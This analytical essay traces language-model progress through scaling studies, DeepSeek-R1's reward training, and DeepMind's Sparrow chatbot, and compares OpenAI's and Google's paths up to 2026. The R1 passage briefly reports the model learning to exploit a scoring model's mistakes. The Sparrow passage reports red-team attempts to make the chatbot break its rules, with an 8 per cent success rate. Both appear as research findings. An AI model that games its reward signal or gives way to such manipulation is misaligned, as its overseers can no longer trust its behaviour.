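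Comparisons across many models suggest that visual and verbal abilities mostly improve together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If seeing and understanding the world were a separate talent, a single number per model would predict it badly. Across tests of all kinds with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average.

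GeoBench, a test that uses images, was one of the exceptions. Google's models scored higher on it than their overall capability predicted, and several of Anthropic's Claude models scored lower. A recent Claude model scored higher than predicted on programming. Models apparently do better at the skills their developers concentrate on. But many of these models had trained on images, so the comparison can't show what training on text alone would achieve.

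Gopher and Chinchilla are better tests of text alone, because DeepMind trained neither on images. Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher but scored no higher on everyday physics. This suggests diminishing returns from text, though it is only one test, and the models also differed in size.

A laboratory could settle the question by training two models of the same size with the same compute, one on text alone and one on text and video. It would ask both models written questions about unfamiliar physical situations, then give each the same few hours of practice with a robot arm. If the text model did as well on the questions but worse with the arm, Hassabis would have been wrong that knowledge requires grounding but right that action does. Present evidence suggests this result is more likely. If the text model also did as well with the arm, little of the grounding argument would remain.

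### How reward makes a reasoning model

Gopher's builders doubted that scale alone would make language models good at mathematics. Much of the later improvement came from reasoning models, which are language models trained through reward to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a language model of 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. It had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Chinchilla. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, but no worked solutions at this stage. Their only instruction was to write its reasoning before its answer.

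The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked each one, by comparing the result with the known solution or by running the submitted code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and there was a further reward for using the right format. The training procedure then compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

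The procedure made the tokens in that answer more likely if A was positive and less likely if A was negative. It limited the size of each change so that the model did not drift too far at once. Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so A is about 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the four correct answers.

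After 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, had improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was well above the average human contestant's score. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7 per cent. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps, although nobody had rewarded it for length or for checking its work.

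Hadsell argued in her talk that models which write one token after another are structurally ill-suited to puzzles such as sudoku, because they cannot go back and change what they have written. DeepMind's experimental DiffusionGemma instead writes a whole block of text and revises it. A reasoning model cannot erase a token, but it can write that a step was wrong and redo it, which weakens her argument. Correcting a step this way takes extra tokens, so her point about speed is stronger than her point about ability.

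R1-Zero was a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, and it scored 46.6 per cent on a strict instruction-following test. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added training examples written in a more human style and rewards from models that judged helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 83.3 per cent on the instruction test and 79.8 per cent on the AIME. On graduate-level science questions it scored 71.5 per cent, slightly below R1-Zero's 75.8. The additions made the model much more pleasant to use, but it is not clear that they improved its reasoning.

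### Why both camps can claim the result

R1-Zero is very strong evidence for Silver's view, because reward raised the score by 62 points while the network and its earlier training stayed the same. Guo and colleagues also argued, as Silver and his co-authors had in 2021, that copying human reasoning may keep a model from finding better ways to think.

OpenAI's models show the same effect. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these figures, with capability on Anthropic's own index:

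| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 was far more capable. The difference is 0.51 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, or about eleven months of progress among the best models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Some of the difference in capability comes from the extra tokens a reasoning model writes when it answers, so training with reward may not explain all of it. But without that training, the extra tokens would probably have helped much less.

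The case for training on text is that a model learns nothing from the reward when all 16 of its answers to a problem are wrong, because they all earn the same reward. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The method therefore needs a model that already guesses fairly well. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 81 per cent. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about one in 60,000. A network that had never trained on text would do even worse, since it would have to produce mathematical notation by chance before it could produce a proof.

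The reward stage was also short. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totalled about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the pretraining text. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and thought this was why the model could produce plausible answers for the reward to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero was less independent of earlier reasoning than the "Zero" in its name suggests.

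Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, generalises this argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the various methods of modern AI are "mostly *harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's figures support him better for 2026 than for the two years before. According to overfeed.news, GPT-4's loss, or prediction error, was about 0.91, so the loss had barely fallen by the time of o3, though o3 was much more capable. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. The model that produced the groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

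The timing of earlier progress favours reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had dated the acceleration to April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although in simulations their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time. According to a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread by a pseudonymous writer, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. That would make sense if each company sped up when it adopted training with reward on a large scale.

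Kambhampati had a more basic objection, that nobody can tell from a fixed test whether a model reasoned or remembered. He also doubted that the written working shows how a model reaches its answer, because the reward reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including the dead ends. The first objection was serious for competition problems, but memory cannot explain new results in mathematics, since there was no solution to remember. The second still stands, but it concerns how the models work, not how much they can do.

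Researchers should be able to divide the credit more precisely by giving a pretrained model a hundred thousand attempts at each of many hard problems, then checking which ones a reward-trained version solves reliably. If the pretrained model had solved nearly all of those problems at least once, reward would mainly have made its rare successes common. If it had never solved many of them, reward would have added something new. To test the stronger claim that reward needs no human text at all, someone would have to train a network from scratch with only a proof checker, as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with only the rules of Go. A new theorem from such a system would strongly support Silver's view.

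### The "era of experience"

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton (2025), who had co-written "Reward is enough", made their case again in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, this time taking language models into account. They granted that training on human data had produced very general systems, while reinforcement learning had mastered games and simulators but had never made the jump to open-ended problems. But they thought that in turning to human data the field had given up something valuable, an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, and they expected agents that learn mostly from their own experience to bring it back.

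Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more through experience, by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton objected to the usual way of rewarding chatbots, in which a person reads an answer and judges it. They wanted rewards based on what happens when the answer is used, which they called grounded. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict how the cake will taste, while someone who has baked and eaten it can report whether it was good. An agent that learns from such predictions can't discover a recipe that its judges underrate. This is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's explanation that human raters had given language models their grounding.

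They listed many possible grounded rewards, including exam results, profit, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. Exam results might work well for a language tutor. Carbon dioxide is a bad choice, because it changes slowly and for thousands of reasons, so an agent could wait for years without learning which of its actions had helped. Guo and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they trained R1 to write, because no program can reliably score writing. When they used another model to score it, prolonged training taught R1 to exploit that model's mistakes, so they kept this part of the training short.

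Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing" can already be checked, and it was at least partly wrong. Less than a year later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began its fastest fall on record. Developers may have added machine-written text to their training data, so the improvement may not have come from human data alone, but learning by prediction was clearly still producing gains.

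Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. Ineffable's first round of funding was reportedly around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on Silver's plans. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" that nobody had anticipated. He put skilled use of language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, but did not explain how he got that figure.

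Sutton's chief complaint is that a language model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. He finds it absurd to expect expert ability from a system that no longer learns. OpenAI's major results in mathematics are evidence against this view, because they came from such a model. His complaint is stronger for an assistant that has to get better at one person's work over several years. Hassabis agrees that learning during use matters, and told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet solved it. One obstacle is that a model that learns from a single new example can lose much of what it knew. Oak Lab proposes giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most hardly change, and continually trying out new random units in the network.

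Sutton and Hadsell disagree about simulated worlds. Sutton thinks generated data is "a big mistake" because the real world is so much more complex than any simulator. Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the problem before they could simulate it, whereas the drone could learn by practising. One of the hosts replied that self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and do well, and Javed answered that their engineers have to keep correcting the simulator. This criticism applies only partly to Genie, because it learned its worlds from data, but it still does not correct itself when a robot finds that a real floor is slippery.

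A long trial would show whether experience matters as much as Silver and Sutton believe. Two agents could start from the same language model and do the same job for a year. One would update its parameters by learning from everything that happened, while the other would only keep notes. If the second agent did as well as the first, the era of experience would need much less new science than Oak Lab expects.

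### How much of the progress was scale

De Freitas said in 2022 that AGI was now all about scale. Four and a half years later Kaplan, whose 2020 formula had persuaded much of the field to build larger models, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

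A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could still have used far more compute than Chinchilla. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute, so even a third of it would be more than 50 times as much as Chinchilla used. Kaplan was comparing two causes of progress, and he still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the causes by modelling capability as

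C = k × log F + b,

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share the same methods and data. They then calculated how fast b had risen among the best models. The answer was about 0.30 units a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold every year.

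Total progress at the frontier was 0.55 units a year, so by these figures better methods account for slightly more than half of it. The uncertainty is large because the three generations gave very different values of k. The sixfold fall could be anything from no fall to a fiftyfold one, and the share due to methods could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths. "Algorithms" is also too narrow a term for b, which includes better training data and everything else that the operation count misses. The study is compatible with Kaplan's statement but too imprecise to confirm it. Kaplan has access to Anthropic's internal records, which are better evidence, although a company may also prefer to be known for its ideas rather than its spending.

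The two causes are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In an invented example, a new network design saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The design was worth little until companies could afford the larger run, so the whole gain can't be credited to the design alone.

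Researchers also need compute to find better methods in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

With the same researchers, ten times the compute for experiments would make progress 2.8 times faster. That figure relies on estimated exponents, but it is hard to dispute that more compute for experiments speeds up progress, so some of what Kaplan counts as algorithmic progress came from scaling up that compute.

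De Freitas was therefore wrong if he meant "scale" narrowly, because training with reward, which helped produce the models of 2026, was a substantial change of method. But his claim has held up rather well if "scale" covers his own wider list of scaling challenges, and nobody has needed the hand-written symbols he dismissed.

Four training runs would give a much better answer than these estimates. A laboratory could train two models with DeepMind's 2022 methods and two with the best methods of 2026, in each case using Chinchilla's compute for one and 170 times as much for the other. If the central figures from Ho and colleagues held for the whole period, the extra compute would add about 0.9 units and the newer methods about 1.4, so the smaller run with 2026 methods would outperform the larger run with 2022 methods. For comparison, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.05 units. If the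 new methods helped much more in the large run than in the small one, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between methods and scale.

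## Why OpenAI was first with GPT-3 and with a public chatbot

OpenAI got ahead of DeepMind twice, with GPT-3 in 2020 and with ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind fell behind in research because of decisions about what to build, and it was slower to release a chatbot because of decisions about who could use it.

DeepMind's research delay was short. It started training Gopher six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, so the question is why it had not started in 2019.

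### Hassabis's view of the first GPT models

Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told UX Magazine that Hassabis considered OpenAI's first two GPT models, from 2018 and 2019, a dead end because he doubted that a system could become intelligent from words without grounding. Hassabis changed his mind in 2020, when GPT-3's answers looked too intelligent to be mere repetition.

Mallaby was summarising what Hassabis remembered years later, but the dates support that account. DeepMind had no very large language model before GPT-3 and began building one soon afterwards.

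Meanwhile, DeepMind was working on reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Mallaby said in the same interview that around 2017 its researchers built Gaia, a simulated landscape of trees, bushes and grass. They thought that human intelligence had developed in nature, which is much less regular than a furnished room, and that artificial intelligence might need a similar environment. Agents in Gaia had to learn tasks such as picking apples, but they could fail ten million times without earning a reward to learn from. Mallaby blames a lack of computing power. DeepMind continued with reinforcement learning anyway.

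Hassabis differed from OpenAI in his doubt about text. Both believed in reinforcement learning, so that belief cannot fully explain why OpenAI was first. In April 2019 an OpenAI system trained by reinforcement learning beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI was working on text at the same time.

He has since described himself as more open-minded, saying in a December 2025 interview, summarised in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, that he had been agnostic about the method. By his account, DeepMind worked on Chinchilla, Sparrow, successors to its game-playing programs and designs inspired by neuroscience in parallel, then moved resources to language models when scaling began to work. This is a fair description of 2021 and 2022, but it is little guide to the years before GPT-3, because DeepMind presented both Chinchilla and Sparrow in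 2022.

### Papers and engineering

Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind engineer, blamed the company's culture in a 2023 blog post, *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*. He was at DeepMind on the day it released AlphaFold (*Why I Started Orbital Materials*, on the same blog) and founded Orbital Materials in 2022 (Dezeen, *Orbital Materials combines ChatGPT with physics to invent "transformational materials"*). But he wrote the post after ChatGPT's release, and he may not have been close to decisions about language models, because he had spent three years at DeepMind researching new materials (The Star, *DeepMind alum wants to use AI*, 2023).

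Godwin thought DeepMind could have built GPT-3 but valued the wrong things for the job. Academic machine learning rewards new algorithms, and reviewers often reject a paper about a large, well-built system as "just engineering". A company that measures itself by papers in leading journals and conferences is unlikely to spend heavily on a project that may never produce one. OpenAI cared more about how intelligent a system seemed to the people using it. Godwin noticed that comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual elite academic background of a machine learning doctorate and many publications.

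Mallaby agrees in his biography, writing that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence, while Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, loved the respect OpenAI gave its engineers. In the UX Magazine interview, Mallaby offered a kinder explanation. When DeepMind started in 2010, hardly anything in AI worked, so it hired neuroscientists, physicists and mathematicians to explore. By the time OpenAI started in 2015, the field existed and the work was increasingly engineering.

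DeepMind's snobbery about engineering was probably real, but it didn't hold the company back for long. Gopher was mostly a feat of engineering, and DeepMind began training it soon after the GPT-3 paper. A company's culture rarely changes that fast, which suggests the snobbery was never strong. AlphaGo and AlphaStar had also needed a great deal of engineering.

Godwin could reply that GPT-3 had made large language models respectable. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020. DeepMind's culture may therefore have stopped it from going first but not from following. But the explanation then depends on how uncertain the project looked before anyone had tried it.

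### A project with no finish line

Godwin pointed out that nobody "solved" anything with GPT-3. AlphaGo had to beat the best human player, and AlphaFold had to predict protein shapes that experimenters had already measured. A language model has a loss, but no particular loss counts as success. OpenAI could use its scaling law to estimate GPT-3's loss in advance, but not to predict what the model would be able to do. Godwin thought OpenAI took a large risk with its money and its researchers' time.

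DeepMind was willing to take risks of a different kind. Mallaby described one in a conversation with David Rubenstein for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. After two years of work, DeepMind had the best program in the world for predicting protein shapes, but it was not accurate enough to help design medicines. The team's leader thought the necessary accuracy was impossible and wanted to declare victory. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings and listened for what he called fluency. He would continue if they kept coming up with new things to try. They did, so he replaced the leader, and by 2020 the team had succeeded.

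This was a brave and very good decision. But a proposal to build GPT-3 would probably have failed the same test. Hassabis was looking for projects with many promising ideas and a clear measure of success, and this proposal had neither. The plan was to make an existing network a hundred times larger and see what happened, which gave scientists little to discuss.

DeepMind could have afforded the gamble, but OpenAI had more to gain from it. According to Godwin, people in 2019 commonly saw OpenAI as a company without a clear focus, whereas DeepMind had a run of famous successes and plenty of projects.

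Uncertainty about what scaling would achieve, made worse by Hassabis's doubts about text, best explains why OpenAI was first. GPT-3 removed much of that uncertainty at no cost to DeepMind, which then moved quickly. This account of motives relies on what people recalled after ChatGPT, although the dates come from documents. A rejected proposal or a computing budget from 2019 would be much better evidence of why DeepMind waited.

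### What Sparrow could do

By September 2022 DeepMind had built Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and cite what it found. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Geoffrey Irving were among the paper's co-authors.

DeepMind's researchers started with Chinchilla and a prompt that showed an agent behaving well in a conversation. They also wrote 23 rules for the chatbot, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They then gave people two kinds of task. In one, people read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. In the other, each person tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a single rule, then reported whether it had.

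The researchers used the answers to train reward models, networks that predict human judgements. Some predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether a reply broke a given rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to score well on both. They repeated the cycle with the improved chatbot so that people could find its remaining weaknesses.

For factual questions, Sparrow could write a search query, send it to Google and base its answer on the result. The person judging the answer saw the evidence beside it. The final version of Sparrow drafted eight replies, four with a search and four without, and gave the one its reward models scored highest.

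| Percentage | Chinchilla with a prompt | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with evidence that raters found plausible and supported | 61 (always searching) | 78 |
| Factual answers that the researchers judged fully true | 44 (without search) | 63 |
| Conversations after which raters called the chatbot trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54 (without search) | 69 |

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false if the source is wrong, so some of the researchers looked up the claims made in 100 conversations with each system. About 80 per cent of Sparrow's answers were true or mostly true. The people in these conversations were not trying to get false answers, and Glaese and colleagues admitted that anyone looking for mistakes could easily find them.

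When testers tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. This is a good result for a research system, but a public chatbot attracts many more attackers. If 100,000 people a day had tried as hard as the testers, about 8,000 would have succeeded.

Sparrow also had weaknesses that the average doesn't show. Training did not make it better at resisting attempts to get it to break the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data for these rules, partly to spare the raters distress. Sparrow's searches did not exclude forums, and it could find web pages that seemed to support bad medical advice. Reinforcement learning also made it rely more on stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions about people.

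The rules also did not cover every kind of harm. The researchers asked people to try to provoke any harmful behavior from the version of Chinchilla guided only by a prompt. At least 19 of the 566 conversations revealed a harm that no specific rule mentioned.

Sparrow would also have been fairly expensive to run. Chinchilla needed less computation than Gopher, but writing eight drafts takes about eight times the computation of writing one. The total is roughly 1.1 trillion operations for each token the user sees, twice what Gopher needed, without counting the reward models. DeepMind could have produced fewer drafts, with some loss of quality.

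### Caution at DeepMind

The Sparrow paper is some of the best evidence of why DeepMind did not release Sparrow, because it predates ChatGPT. The paper said the rules would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". The researchers had chosen the rules to test a training method and never meant the list to be complete. They also saw dialogue as a step towards debate, Irving's proposal for supervising more capable systems.

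Two months earlier, Hassabis had told Fridman that language models were not ready for wide release. He has kept to this view. Dubach, in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, quotes him as saying that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. Dubach adds that Hassabis wanted something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the world's best scientists working carefully on AGI for a decade or two.

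The remark could be self-serving, since OpenAI had already released a public chatbot first. But it matches what Hassabis said in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so it deserves more trust than most recollections. DeepMind's caution still doesn't show that it was about to release Sparrow and held back only because of Sparrow's faults. The researchers could have started adding rules and collecting more data for a launch, but the paper reads much more like research into supervising AI than preparation for a product.

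DeepMind had little reason to prepare a public chatbot. Google was giving it nearly a billion dollars a year, by Mallaby's figures, and DeepMind had no chatbot customers to satisfy. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that this money let DeepMind's scientists do exploratory research without worrying as much about revenue. Mallaby told Rubenstein that even in the company's first years, when investors asked where the product was, Hassabis would answer that this was the biggest invention in human history and ask whether they really wanted him to name a product.

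The same independence kept DeepMind apart from the Google divisions that could have released a public chatbot. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had tried to separate DeepMind from Google. According to Axios, they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge a billion dollars, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. DeepMind seems unlikely to have volunteered to build Google's next consumer service during that dispute, though this is an inference that no document confirms.

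### LaMDA, Google's other unreleased chatbot

Google had a second chatbot, LaMDA, built by researchers outside DeepMind. Like Sparrow, it could search for information, and the developers of both systems asked people to judge conversations against individual rules. LaMDA's developers trained it on examples and had it choose among several possible replies. Glaese and colleagues noted that LaMDA was not trained with reinforcement learning.

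Google previewed LaMDA in May 2021 but had still not opened it to the general public when ChatGPT came out 18 months later. Yet Google's researchers outside DeepMind had taken text seriously from the start. Google Brain had helped to invent the transformer, and in 2022 Google trained PaLM, a language model almost twice the size of Gopher. If doubts about language models had been the main reason for DeepMind's delay, these researchers should have released a chatbot first. Some of the reasons for the delay must therefore have had nothing to do with DeepMind's theory of intelligence.

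Google's search business is an obvious possible reason that OpenAI was first. Google earns money when people search and click on advertisements, and somebody who gets a complete answer from a chatbot may do neither. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release because it feared for search. That fear is well documented only from then on, but earlier it could have discouraged Google from helping to create a product that threatened its business.

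Google also had a reputation to protect. People expect it to give correct answers, so a false one does more damage to Google than to a little-known company. Later events suggest the risk was real. *Book Review*, a critical essay on Mallaby's biography, describes Bard, the chatbot Google rushed out within months of ChatGPT, as unreliable and annoying. According to the essay, Mallaby blames Google's size, internal power struggles and aversion to risk. The reviewer finds this too simple, since the same large company had produced the transformer and much else. But a company can be good at inventing network designs and still be slow to approve consumer products.

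Anthropic is a better test of whether caution alone could delay a chatbot's release. It had no search engine or famous name to protect. Its founders included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, so they hardly doubted language models. Anthropic had also built a chatbot, and Sparrow's developers compared their methods with the ones behind it, but Anthropic had not released it by November 2022.

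So a laboratory could believe in scale, have a good chatbot and still decide to wait. This makes DeepMind's stated caution more plausible, although Google's commercial worries may also have been a reason to wait. With so few companies to compare, nobody can say how much each reason contributed.

### Did DeepMind lose the people it needed?

Researchers were leaving DeepMind, but mostly too late to explain either delay. By an informal count in early 2023, six of the Chinchilla paper's 22 authors had left within about a year, four of them for OpenAI. That was a serious loss for a small team, but DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla and went on to build Sparrow, so it still had enough people to produce a chatbot.

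OpenAI was also losing people. Nearly half of GPT-3's authors had left in under three years, many of them for Anthropic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT without them. About a fifth of the GPT-3 team left each year, compared with a little over a quarter of the Chinchilla team.

Google's wider loss of researchers may have mattered more. Almost all the inventors of the transformer had left by early 2023, so Google had fewer people who understood the technology deeply and could argue for a product. The researchers who remained still built PaLM.

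### OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit

According to *Book Review*, OpenAI's leaders expected AI to change the world but had no idea how popular ChatGPT would be. Mallaby's biography adds that OpenAI released it somewhat hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar chatbot. Without the rumour, the first famous chatbot might have appeared months later, possibly from another company.

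Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, therefore, foresaw how successful a public chatbot would be. In the autumn of 2022, it looked like a modest product with a good chance of embarrassing its maker, and OpenAI was more willing to try it. Godwin thinks most of OpenAI's advantage came from its speed and eagerness in releasing things, not from faster discovery. He wrote that most of its leaders had made their careers in products. He also saw a drawback to this attitude, and found the rushed addition of a chatbot to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, "a little chilling".

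This also helps reconcile two of Mallaby's statements. He told UX Magazine that Hassabis changed his mind about language models in 2020, but told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that DeepMind was not really worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT. Hassabis could have accepted the method in 2020 without seeing OpenAI as a serious threat. By the usual standards of research he had no reason to see it as one, since Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 and AlphaFold had made a scientific breakthrough that OpenAI could not match. DeepMind was comparing papers and test scores rather than numbers of users, which is where ChatGPT won.

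Hassabis reacted very differently. When Mallaby visited as ChatGPT was spreading, Hassabis told him that this was war and that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn.

### The merger of 2023

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model of its own, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Mallaby's book. DeepMind had already built several, but now a language model, later called Gemini, became the company's main product, and DeepMind had to work with the rest of Google to produce it.

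In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. He later explained the merger by saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two attempts to build the most capable model in the world, and that having two groups was becoming complicated (Fortune, 2026).

The split in computing power explains the merger well, but it is a poor explanation for the earlier delay. Google had enough computing power to train both Chinchilla and PaLM, each good enough for a chatbot, and it released neither. The split became a serious handicap only once Google was trying to beat OpenAI's next model.

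The merger could easily have failed. The two groups had been rivals, did not much like each other, and worked eight time zones apart, Mallaby told UX Magazine. But by late 2025 Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's models on public leaderboards, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Fortune reported that Alphabet's shares had risen by about 65 per cent by the end of that year. Mallaby told Axios that people had underestimated the competitive side of Hassabis, who had shipped commercial video games long before DeepMind.

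The recovery suggests that DeepMind and Google were behind in 2022 more because they had not made a chatbot a priority than because they lacked the ability to build one. Once Google did make it a priority, the researchers it already had could compete. Catching up still took them more than two and a half years, which gave OpenAI time to build an enormous lead in users.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

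Google's lead did not last. At a conference in May 2026, it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in July. Nolan reported that by August, Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, blamed this setback on a failure to prioritize programming. One of them said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on models that could write software and carry out long tasks. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in those areas. If the engineers are right, Google focused too much on its chatbot in 2025, after neglecting the chatbot as a product in 2022.

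*Book Review* instead blames Hassabis for spreading his team across weather forecasting, theorem proving, video and new ways of generating text while other laboratories concentrated on language models. This criticism has some merit, but the same breadth of interests produced AlphaFold, and Hassabis had taken Gemini to the top a few months earlier. The reviewer himself thinks it was reasonable to look for a successor to today's method.

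On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chairman and Kavukcuoglu would take over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu works in California and reports to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. The engineers who spoke to Nolan saw the change as a transfer of power from London to California and a further loss of independence. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its freedom in research.

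Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato, went with him. Google said the two announcements were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that the reasons for such departures included frustration at being behind, exhaustion from 60-hour weeks, and the hope of getting rich when a rival went public. The departures are evidence of trouble in 2026, but much weaker evidence of what went wrong in 2022.

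The reviewer's prediction of a "slow slide into irrelevance" looks premature, because Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, was one of the six people who wrote the Gopher paper's case for large language models in 2021.
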